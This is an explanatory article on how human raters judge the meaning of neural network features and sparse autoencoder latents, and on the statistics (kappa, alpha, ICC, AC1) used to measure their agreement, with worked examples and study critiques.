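# Rater expertise, agreement and pattern-seeking bias in interpreting neural network features

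## What raters are shown and what they are asked

Interpretability research studies which internal parts of a trained neural network respond to which inputs, and how those parts shape the output. Much of this work relies on human judgment. A researcher picks one part of a network, collects the inputs that activate it most, and asks a person to read them and decide whether they have something in common. How far this judgment can be trusted depends on who makes it, how often different people reach the same one, and how readily people see a theme in unrelated examples.

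### Activations, directions and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns a token into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. Image networks work in much the same way on patches of a picture.

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a 512-neuron layer of a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

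One explanation is that the network stores its information along directions that do not line up with single neurons. A direction is a set of weights, one per neuron, and its value is the sum of each neuron's activation times its weight. In a layer of three neurons with activations (2, 0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the value 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two properties of the input are each stored on their own neuron, and the pair is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both properties, but the two directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. A network may also store more properties than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

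Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. A dictionary entry is called a latent, and f is its activation. To compute f, the SAE subtracts b from the activations, takes a weighted sum of the result, adds a learned constant, and replaces any negative value with zero. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

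Neurons, directions and latents each give one number per input, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any such function of the input as a unit. Strictly, a "feature" is the property of the input that a unit is thought to respond to, such as "is written in French", but many papers also use the word for the latent.

### The rater's page

Raters usually see a page about one unit, made up mainly of its top-activating examples. For a language model, these are short passages from a large dataset, with the tokens on which the unit was active marked in colour or brackets. For an image network, the examples are pictures, often with the active patches highlighted.

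Suppose a latent (invented for the purpose) has these four passages at the top of its page, with the active tokens in italics:

- The *senators* left before the vote.
- Both *parties* rejected the budget.
- The minister blamed her *advisers*.
- Turnout fell among younger *voters*.

Every sentence is about politics, and every marked word is a plural noun. One rater writes down "politics". Another writes "plural nouns".

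Many pages show more than the top examples. The interface that Bricken and colleagues published also includes passages from lower activation levels, because a unit with several meanings can seem to have only one if only its strongest examples are shown. For their Arabic script latent, Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which it was strongly active (above 5 on its scale) but 25% of those on which it was barely active. For the invented latent, a weaker example such as "She watered the *tomatoes*" would be strong evidence against "politics", but a rater shown only the top four examples would not see it.

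The page may also list the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. The Arabic latent raised the probability of tokens that make up Arabic characters, which supports the interpretation drawn from its input examples. Some pages add ablations, in which the researcher sets the unit to zero, runs the rest of the model and marks the predictions that get better or worse. A rater with all of this evidence is doing a rather different job from one with only ten highlighted sentences, even if both give the same rating.

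### Four tasks

The simplest question is whether a unit is interpretable at all. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters looked at latents from two kinds of SAE in random order, decided whether some explanation covered each latent's behaviour, particularly on the strongest examples, and chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The page did not show which SAE or layer a latent came from, though a technical fault let raters know when they were judging one group of latents. Five raters covered 150 latents from one model and seven covered 192 from another, which works out to one rater per latent. The newer kind of SAE scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% interval 0 to 0.26), but the design could not show whether a second rater would have given the same answers.

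Bricken and colleagues used a finer scale. One of them scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a latent. The rubric covered his confidence in the explanation, how well it fit the examples and the promoted words, and how specific it was. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents. The team considered intervals scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

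A "No" on such a scale means that the rater found no pattern in the time available. Bricken and colleagues had a latent that fired on some strings in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, but not on others, for no obvious reason. On closer inspection, they noticed that the strings it fired on decoded into ordinary text. A rater who did not know base64, or did not think to decode the strings, could reasonably have called that latent meaningless.

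Writing a label, a short description of what the unit responds to, takes more work from the rater and reveals more. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave 21 people five images for each of two latents, with scores of low, medium or high printed on the patches, and asked them for the common concept. For one latent the answers included "tree branches", "background/tree", and a longer one saying that the latent followed the branches and the area around the bird, and so might track the animal's habitat or its size. Before computing any agreement, somebody has to decide whether these are one idea in different words or three different ideas. The team then dropped the participants whose labels for both latents were missing or very vague, which left 16. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the remaining labels look tidier than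 the full set did.

In other studies, raters only judge whether an existing label, often written by a language model, fits the feature. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience independently rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 latents and counted a rating of 4 or more as a pass. In a cruder version, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common evaluation, people see highly activating inputs and are asked whether the label describes them.

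They also show that asking raters only about a unit's top examples favours labels that are too broad. Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the dataset holds six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. The rater's score for a label is the share of those three that it describes, called recall. "Dog" gets 0.67 and "pet" gets 1, but "animal" also gets 1, because the rater isn't asked about the other three pictures. Precision is the share of the pictures covered by the label on which the unit is active. It catches the error by giving "animal" 0.5, but it gives "dog" a perfect score even though that label misses the cat. On the four sentences above, "politics", "plural nouns" and "English" all score 100% when raters are asked only about the top examples.

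Instructions can influence the choice between such labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model judge, in which the most strongly activating words are the primary evidence and the surrounding text is context. This rule favours the label "plural nouns". A person without such a rule picks their own convention, and may not notice doing so.

The last of the four tasks is to predict which new inputs activate the unit. It is the only one with a right answer, because predictions can be checked against the network's own activations. Chiaburu and colleagues had participants score every patch of ten further images, five on which the latent was highly active and five chosen at random. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English each made 450 activation predictions across 30 latents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5.6-Terra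 instead of human raters. The model receives an explanation of a latent, in pictures or in words, and picks which of two images activates it more, over 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image model.

### Intruder detection

Raters can make predictions without a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted an older test of topic models in which people pick out the word that does not belong. Their rater sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other latent but not this one, and has randomly chosen tokens highlighted so that the highlighting alone does not identify it. The rater tries to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

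Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% when the passages came from the highest activation levels. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. So people could often see what the passages had in common without having to put it into words. The task was designed to test this, because Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a human can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating text.

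Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves. They report the 65% for "a human", and a second person's answers appear only for a subset of 40 latents, with three to five trials each. The 65% is evidence about what someone who helped design the test can do, and it cannot be used to estimate how much raters in general would vary. The scores for single latents are also noisy. With ten trials, near the low end of what the human saw, the measured accuracy for a latent whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

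Even when a test has right answers, researchers must choose the accuracy at which a latent counts as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reused the five-way test on latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, and called a latent interpretable at an accuracy of 0.5 or more. Of the 141 latents, 61 met the weaker criterion of beating chance at the 5% significance level.

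Nor does success at the test pick out a label. Put an intruder about baking among the political sentences, and the rater who thinks "politics" finds it at once. The rater who thinks "plural nouns" probably finds it as well, since the randomly marked words are unlikely all to be plurals. To tell the labels apart one needs sentences on which they make different predictions:

| New sentence | "Politics" | "Plural nouns" | "Plural nouns in political text" |
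|---|---|---|---|
| The senator resigned on Friday. | active | silent | silent |
| The roses need pruning in March. | silent | active | silent |

Two sentences are enough here if it is clear whether the latent activates on each. If it activates on neither, only the narrow label in the last column fits.

### Three questions about the same latent

The politics/plural-nouns latent makes it possible to keep apart three questions that are easy to run together.

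The two raters would both tick "Yes, interpretable" and then write different labels, so they agree that the latent has a meaning but disagree on what it is. Anyone measuring agreement, with or without a correction for chance, has to specify which of these judgments they are comparing and whether "politics" and "plural nouns in political text" count as a match.

Both descriptions fit the examples, since the sentences are about politics and the marked words are plural nouns. But raters can easily report the topic when the marks point to the grammar, and crowdworkers have made this mistake in practice. Ten people who all wrote "corruption scandals" would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Raters who agreed on a theme in randomly drawn passages would be wrong too.

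*Does the pattern belong to the unit?* A pattern in the top examples can come from the dataset rather than the unit. Chiaburu and colleagues showed their participants images from a collection of bird photographs, so "bird" would have been a correct description of the top images for any latent, or for a direction chosen at random. Comparing the examples with the whole dataset helps. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent was active, a gap too large to be explained by the makeup of the dataset.

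Even then, the pattern describes only when the latent is active. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from the information being present in the activations, through recovering the right direction, to having an account that predicts how the network will behave under changes the account was not fitted to. Reading examples provides evidence for the lower levels, but the upper levels require intervening on the network, because it may not use a feature that people can describe well. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero throughout a passage, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens.

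## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers test how much a rating depends on who gives it by having at least two people rate the same units separately and calculating how well their answers match. Several statistics measure this agreement, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. The right choice depends on the type of answer, how many people rated each unit, and what share of the units they accepted.

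### Two raters and a yes-or-no question

Percent agreement is the share of units on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose raters A and B each judge 100 latents, each calls 50 of them interpretable, and they disagree on 8:

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 46 | 4 |
| A: not interpretable | 4 | 46 |

Percent agreement is (46 + 46) / 100 = 92%. It is easy to understand and works for any set of categories, but it counts agreements that happen by chance. If both raters had flipped a coin for every latent, they would still have agreed on about 50 of the 100.

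Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the raters got beyond that level:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own rate of saying yes but handed out the answers without regard to the latents. If A accepts a share a of the latents and B accepts a share b, then

Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

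In the example, Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as their individual rates would produce by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. It suits two raters who both rate every unit using unordered categories. With more than two categories, Pₑ is the sum of the products of the two raters' rates for each category.

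### Graded answers

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a Yes/Maybe/No scale this throws information away, because "Yes" against "Maybe" is a smaller difference of opinion than "Yes" against "No". Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a penalty w:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share)

Both sums run over all combinations of answers, and the expected shares come from the raters' own rates, as before. The penalty is 0 when the answers match. With linear weights it is 1 for neighbouring answers and 2 for "Yes" against "No". With quadratic weights these penalties become 1 and 4.

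Take two invented pairs of raters who judge 100 latents. All four people answer "Yes" 50 times, "Maybe" 30 times and "No" 20 times.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70 | 70 |
| Neighbouring answers | 30 | 10 |
| "Yes" against "No" | 0 | 20 |
| Plain kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.75 | 0.26 |

By chance, 42% of the latents would get neighbouring answers and 20% would get "Yes" from one rater and "No" from the other. The quadratic-weighted kappa for the first pair is therefore 1 − 0.30 / (0.42 + 4 × 0.20) = 0.75. Plain kappa is the same for both pairs, although the second pair gave opposite answers on a fifth of the latents.

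The weights in weighted kappa set how much each disagreement counts, and researchers should choose them before they see the ratings. *From Input to Output* is a good example. It used quadratic weights for plausibility ratings on a five-point scale, and unweighted kappa where the two researchers sorted latents into types.

### More than two raters, and gaps in the data

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of ratings per unit. For each latent it takes the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. If n people rate the latent and nⱼ of them choose category j, that share is

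Pᵢ = (sum over j of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

Five raters form ten pairs. If four say yes and one says no, six pairs agree, so Pᵢ, the share of pairs that agree, is 0.6. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all latents, and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's overall rate. Kappa then follows from the same formula as before.

Raw pairwise agreement has a minimum that readers may overlook. When five people answer yes or no, the most even split is three to two, which still leaves four of the ten pairs in agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the general formula for this minimum, which is 33% for three raters and 40% for five.

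Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement, Pₑ, from all the raters' pooled answers. This makes it suitable for crowdwork, where each latent may have a different set of raters, but it also means that differences in strictness affect it differently from Cohen's kappa. Suppose A accepts 70 latents out of 100, and B accepts only 30 of those 70. They agree on 60 latents. Cohen's Pₑ is 0.42, which gives a kappa of 0.31. The pooled acceptance rate is 50%, so the pooled Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa falls to 0.20. The pooled kappa is lower because its Pₑ doesn't account for the difference in strictness between A and B.

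Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between ratings that different people gave the same unit, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two ratings drawn from the whole pool. For yes-or-no answers, the distance is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they differ. In the first example, Dₒ is 0.08. The pool holds 100 yeses and 100 noes, so two ratings drawn from it differ with probability 100/199, or 0.503. This gives α = 1 − 0.08 / 0.503 = 0.84. With complete data on a reasonable number of latents, alpha and the pooled kappa barely differ.

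Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. For numerical scores, the distance can be the squared difference between ratings. Units with only one rating are excluded because there is no second rating to compare, so alpha could not have measured agreement in the gated SAE study.

The choice of distance matters a lot when raters can pick several labels from a list. Suppose the list has 20 themes, and for the politics/plural-nouns latent one rater ticks only "politics" and the other only "plural nouns". Compared box by box, they match on 18 of 20 boxes, or 90%, because both left the same 18 empty. With a distance based on overlap between the ticked labels, their agreement would be zero. Menzner and Leidner point out that irrelevant options raise the box-by-box figure without making anyone more reliable on the options that matter. They still see a case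 for counting empty boxes in some tasks, since an engineer who leaves a box blank on an aircraft inspection form is giving useful information. Raters labeling latents are unlikely to consider every theme on a long list, so overlap is usually the better measure for them.

### Numerical scores and rankings

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for numerical scores, such as those on the scale that Bricken and colleagues used. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the units:

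ICC = (variance between units) / (variance between units + variance within units)

The variance within units is the spread of scores that different raters give the same latent. An ICC near 1 means the score depends mostly on the latent, and one near 0 means it depends mostly on the rater or on noise.

People sometimes report a rank correlation instead, such as Spearman's, which measures whether two raters put the units in the same order. Order is a weaker requirement than agreement. Here are invented scores for five latents:

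| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Rater B | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 1, even though the raters never give the same score. If a latent counts as interpretable when it scores above 8, rater A accepts four latents and rater B accepts one.

Different versions of the ICC give values from 0.11 to 1 for these ten scores. The one-way version assumes that a different set of people scored each latent, and gives 0.11. The two-way version for absolute agreement accounts for the same two people having scored every latent. The estimated variance is 5 between latents and 8 between raters, so this version gives 5/13, or 0.38. The consistency version ignores any constant gap between raters and gives 1. Absolute agreement is appropriate when scores have to clear a fixed threshold, and consistency is enough when a researcher only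 wants to choose the best few latents. Readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret the ICC it reports.

Matching averages are weak evidence of agreement too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied scores that a language model assigns to explanations of latents. In one test, the model reads an explanation and decides which passages activate the latent. Across four text collections, the average score for one small model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ICC was only 0.15. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since a latent can respond to something common in computer code and rare in Wikipedia.

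An ICC also depends on which latents are in the study. If the variance between latents is 9 and the variance within them is 1, the ICC is 0.9. If the study keeps only the latents that look good and the variance between them falls to 1, the ICC drops to 0.5, even though the raters make the same errors. Kappa has a similar problem, which comes up very often in interpretability research.

### When raters accept almost every latent

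Return to the two raters and the 100 latents. They again disagree on 8, but this time each of them calls 95 interpretable.

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 91 | 4 |
| A: not interpretable | 4 | 1 |

Percent agreement is still 92%. Expected agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. Two raters who each accepted 95 of the 100 latents at random would agree on about 90 or 91 of the 100, compared with 92 for these raters.

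The table helps explain the low figure. Each rater rejected five latents, but only one latent is on both lists. Agreement can also be calculated separately for each answer. It is 2 × 91 / (2 × 91 + 8), or 96%, for "interpretable" and 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 8), or 20%, for "not interpretable".

This matters because many people who publish a dictionary want to show that most of its latents are interpretable. If they succeed, nearly all the evidence about whether the raters can tell good latents from bad ones comes from the few that at least one rater rejected. If two raters reject five latents each, kappa can take only six values, from −0.05 if they have no rejections in common to 1 if they reject the same five. Each additional latent that both reject raises kappa by 0.21.

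*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real data. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, and kappa was 0.18. When the team altered the table to split the agreed cases almost evenly between yes and no, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

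It is also not unusual for the coefficient to fall to zero or below. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people grade academic writing, this happened to alpha despite high raw agreement, on criteria where raters seldom gave one of the scores and gave it to different texts. Correlations also failed, because a correlation is undefined when one rater gives every item the same score.

### Is the low kappa a fault?

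Critics of kappa call this result a paradox, and they have a reasonable case. If two raters each judge 96% of latents correctly, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on good and bad latents, they will agree on about 92% of latents regardless of how many are interpretable. But kappa will be about 0.85 if half the latents are interpretable, 0.51 if 95% are, and 0.18 if 99% are. A researcher who improves a dictionary could therefore see kappa fall and wrongly conclude that the raters had become careless. For the same reason, kappas from two dictionaries with different acceptance rates are not comparable.

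A second objection, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) attributes to the statistician Kilem Gwet, is that the formula for expected agreement, Pₑ, treats every rating as though it had been assigned at random, which isn't true of raters who read passages carefully. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of the kappa formula but sets expected agreement for a yes-or-no question to 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yeses. This value can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the answers become more lopsided. Another alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), fixes expected agreement at 0.5, so the formula reduces to 2Pₒ − 1.

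| | Each accepts 50 | Each accepts 95 | Each accepts 95 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The last column shows the problem with the alternatives. Two people who accept 95% of latents without reading anything have an expected AC1 of 0.90. Menzner and Leidner show more generally that AC1 and PABAK can be well above zero when two people draw their answers independently at the same lopsided rate. They advise researchers to choose the main statistic in advance, report the raw agreement and the rates, and treat the other coefficients as checks.

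Kappa's defenders also have a good answer to the first objection. Kraemer and colleagues argued that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the things being rated are very alike. For example, when 99% of latents are interpretable, the imaginary raters who are right 96% of the time each reject about 5% of latents, and four out of five of those rejections are mistakes. The kappa of 0.18 fairly reflects that one rater's "No" carries little information in that dictionary, even though their "Yes" is almost always right.

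When raw agreement is high but kappa is low, the raters agree on most latents, but their ratings provide little evidence that they can pick out the uninterpretable ones. That ability matters when the claim is that nearly all latents are interpretable, because a rater who approved everything would report the same success. The 2 × 2 table needs only four cells and lets readers see this problem, which AC1 would hide.

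Researchers can also get more rejections by mixing in units that raters often find meaningless, such as single neurons, without telling raters which are which. Kappa will usually rise, but it then measures agreement on the whole mixture. Some of the increase comes from the easy contrast between neurons and latents, and is little evidence of whether two people would agree on which latents to reject.

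Kappa is also harder to interpret when raters differ in strictness. One of the two ophthalmologists rejected two left eyes and the other rejected seven, so they had to disagree on some eyes. Kowalska and colleagues calculate that the highest kappa possible with those totals is 0.41. The observed kappa of 0.18 looks less poor compared with that maximum, but the low maximum is itself evidence that the ophthalmologists applied different standards.

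### How many latents are enough

Kappa from a sample of latents is an estimate. Its large-sample standard error is approximately

SE = √( Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / (N(1 − Pₑ)²) )

where N is the number of units. Suppose the raters from the first example had judged only 40 latents, with the same rates of agreement and acceptance. Then

SE = √( 0.92 × 0.08 / (40 × 0.5²) ) = √0.00736 = 0.086

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, or ±0.17. The estimate of 0.84 is compatible with anything from 0.67 to perfect agreement. (The upper end comes out just above 1, which is impossible and a sign that 40 is small for this approximation.) One changed answer would move kappa by about 0.05. To reduce the margin to ±0.05, the raters would need to judge about 450 latents.

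The formula treats Pₑ as a known number, although Pₑ is also estimated from the ratings. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a longer formula in 1969 that accounts for this. The two formulas give the same result in the balanced example. When each rater accepts 95 of the 100 latents, the short formula gives a standard error of 0.29 and the longer one gives 0.18. Even the smaller figure gives an interval from about −0.19 to 0.50 around the estimate of 0.16. Neither formula is very trustworthy with so few rejections, and resampling the latents many times by computer is a sensible alternative.

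Some programs print a standard error that is valid only if the true kappa is zero. It is suitable for testing whether raters agree more than chance, but not for calculating an interval around the estimate. The interval that Kowalska and colleagues report for the left eyes, −0.02 to 0.38, matches one calculated with this standard error. The 1969 formula gives roughly −0.18 to 0.54 for the same table.

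All of these formulas assume that the rated cases are independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn that counting both eyes of each dog as separate cases makes confidence intervals too narrow, because the two eyes tend to be alike. Bricken and colleagues scored more than two activation intervals per unit on average, so an agreement study built the same way would have fewer independent cases than scored intervals.

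The standard error also reflects only how much measured agreement would vary if the same two people rated new samples of latents, and leaves out variation between raters. Estimating how far researchers in general agree requires a sample of researchers, and two colleagues from the same lab are a very small and rather unusual sample, even if they rate a thousand latents.

### What "substantial" means

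Papers often describe a kappa value with a word. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They recommended it as a useful guide, but according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Other scales use different cutoffs. The 0.18 for the dogs' eyes is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on two others.

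Labels such as "substantial" are also applied loosely. *From Input to Output* describes 70% agreement, with a kappa of 0.576, as substantial, but that kappa is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. With 40 latents, the sampling error is large enough that the true kappa could fall in either category.

The Landis and Koch labels for kappa are even less reliable when applied to other statistics. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for two clinicians' diagnoses of one personality disorder, so the same diagnoses show "moderate" agreement by one statistic and "substantial" agreement by the other. For ICCs, van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 and above as good and anything below 0.50 as poor, but warn that lower values may be acceptable in some applications. None of these cut-offs comes from evidence about how much agreement a particular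 use of the ratings requires. For example, more rater mistakes are acceptable when screening latents for a demonstration than when labelling them for a safety monitor.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is the degree to which they measure what they are supposed to. Every statistic in this section measures reliability, which can be high even when validity is low, because two raters with the same bias can agree on wrong ratings.

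Suppose that two people label 100 latents, and that the top passages for each latent share a topic. For 60 latents, that topic is what activates them. The other 40 are like the politics/plural-nouns latent, but respond only to the grammatical form of the marked words, and the shared topic is an accident. Both raters ignore the marking and label each latent with the topic of its passages. Their labels all match, so percent agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, even though both raters are wrong on 40 latents.

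Suppose a third person looks at the marked words and labels all 100 latents correctly. She agrees with each of the others on 60 latents, while they agree with each other on all 100, so by any of these statistics she is the unreliable rater. If the team settles disagreements by majority vote, it will throw out 40 correct labels. Hiring more raters with the same habit as the first two would make the agreement look more secure without correcting any labels. Showing everyone a suggested label could create such a habit even among careful people.

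On yes-or-no questions with a right answer, disagreement between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average, but high agreement does not guarantee that they are accurate. When they disagree, one of them is right. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Two raters who agree on 92 of 100 latents could therefore have an average accuracy anywhere from 4% to 96%.

Reliability still limits validity, because a measurement that changes when nothing relevant has changed cannot be trusted. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model explain one latent five times, each time from a different random sample of the passages that activated it most. The explanations were nearly identical. The researchers then scored each explanation by how well another language model could use it to predict the latent's activations. The scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect,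 so no single score could be a valid measure of how good the explanation was.

Raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. When the examples fit two labels equally well, such as "politics" and "plural nouns", training could make the raters choose the same label, but it could not show which one is right.

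## How far researchers agree, on whether a feature has a meaning and on which one

Researchers can calculate agreement only if at least two people have rated the same units. Several large human studies of SAEs published no agreement figure, and most of those that did used two raters. Those raters agreed closely when judging whether a given description was accurate, but less when deciding what kind of meaning a latent had.

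### One rater for each latent

Researchers designed the biggest rating exercises to compare kinds of SAE, so they spread their raters over as many latents as possible. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the five raters for the language model Pythia-2.8B each judged 30 latents. These came in 15 pairs, one for each place in the model where the team had trained SAEs. Each pair had one latent from the older kind of SAE and one from the newer kind.

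A score from this sort of study mixes three quantities:

score = q + s + e

Here q is how clear the latent is to raters in general, s is how lenient or strict the individual rater is, and e is anything specific to that rater's reading of that latent, such as not recognising base64.

The same person scored both latents in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that rater's strictness, s. Large differences in strictness would also show up in the raw answers, because the team sampled latents at random. If all five raters had the same standard and 70% of latents met it, each would accept about 21 of their 30, give or take 2 or 3. If one accepted 27 and another 15, their standards would very probably be different.

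The design cannot separate q from e. Two raters who each accept 21 of 30 latents may have the same idea of what counts as a pattern or quite different ones. If they had rated the same 30 latents, they could have agreed on all of them or on as few as 12. Having a second person rate each latent solves this, because there is no particular reason for one person's idiosyncratic readings to recur in another's. The covariance between the two raters' scores then estimates the variance of q, and the remaining variance in each rater's scores is due to e.

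If the only aim is to compare two dictionaries, rating each latent once makes better use of a fixed number of ratings than rating half as many latents twice. Let V_q and V_e be the variances of q and e, and let R be the number of ratings per dictionary. The variance of a dictionary's average score is (V_q + V_e) / R with one rating per latent and (2V_q + V_e) / R with two. When V_q and V_e are equal, the variance is 50% higher with two. The gated SAE study therefore used its raters efficiently for comparing dictionaries, although the result was still inconclusive for each model separately. The interval for the newer SAE's advantage ran from −0.07 to 0.33 on Pythia-2.8B and from −0.04 to 0.29 on Gemma-7B.

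Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, followed a similar plan for a new kind of SAE called JumpReLU, which sets a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. They compared it with gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it mostly had a single meaning, for a total of 405 ratings. The published method does not specify whether the five raters got the same latent from a given SAE. Agreement between them can be measured, for example with Fleiss' kappa, only if they did. The results section gives only the distribution of answers for each kind of SAE.

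The three distributions looked alike, and the team concluded that the three kinds of SAE are similarly interpretable. Each distribution is based on 135 ratings. If about 70% of the answers were "Yes", the share of "Yes" answers for two kinds of SAE would have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

Rater error makes real differences between dictionaries harder to detect. Suppose that 80% of the latents in one dictionary are interpretable and 65% in another, and that raters reject 15% of the interpretable latents and accept 15% of the uninterpretable ones. The first dictionary would score 71% and the second 60.5%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 10.5, which a small study could easily miss. If a study finds no difference and doesn't report rater agreement, readers can't tell whether the dictionaries are similar or the raters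 are too inconsistent to distinguish them.

Measuring agreement would have taken little extra work. Second ratings for 30 of the 150 Pythia-2.8B latents would have given each of the five raters six more to do. A kappa of 0.84 from 30 latents would have a margin of error of about ±0.19, which is wide but good enough to distinguish fairly consistent raters from very inconsistent ones.

### Controls instead of a second rater

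Another way to check a rater is to mix in items with a known answer, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They defined a latent's sensitivity as how reliably it activates on texts that resemble its activating examples. To estimate it, they had a language model write texts similar to 15 of a latent's activating examples, then counted how many of the new texts activated it.

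A low score could mean that the latent is unreliable or that the language model wrote poor imitations. To find out which, human annotators saw several activating examples and one new text, and rated the new text as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. They rated 102 new texts without knowing where each came from:

| Source of the new text | Texts | Ratings |
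|---|---|---|
| Written by the model for this latent, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real activating example of this latent | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% at least closely related |
| Written by the model for some other latent | 16 | all weakly related or unrelated |

The controls show that the annotators could do the task. They also give a rough idea of the noise, since annotators rated four of the 24 real examples as less than indistinguishable. Agreement between two raters could not have provided this information.

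Controls have a different weakness in that they are usually easy, because a text written for an unrelated latent is far from the examples. Recognising such a text is little evidence that two people would draw the line between "indistinguishable" and "closely related" in the same place, and the main result depends on that line. The counts suggest that each text was rated once, and Tian and colleagues report no agreement between annotators. At least one author did some of the rating. The comparison is also imprecise, because with 24 real examples the 95% interval for the gap between 79% and 83% runs from about 14 points in favour of the generated texts to 22 points against them.

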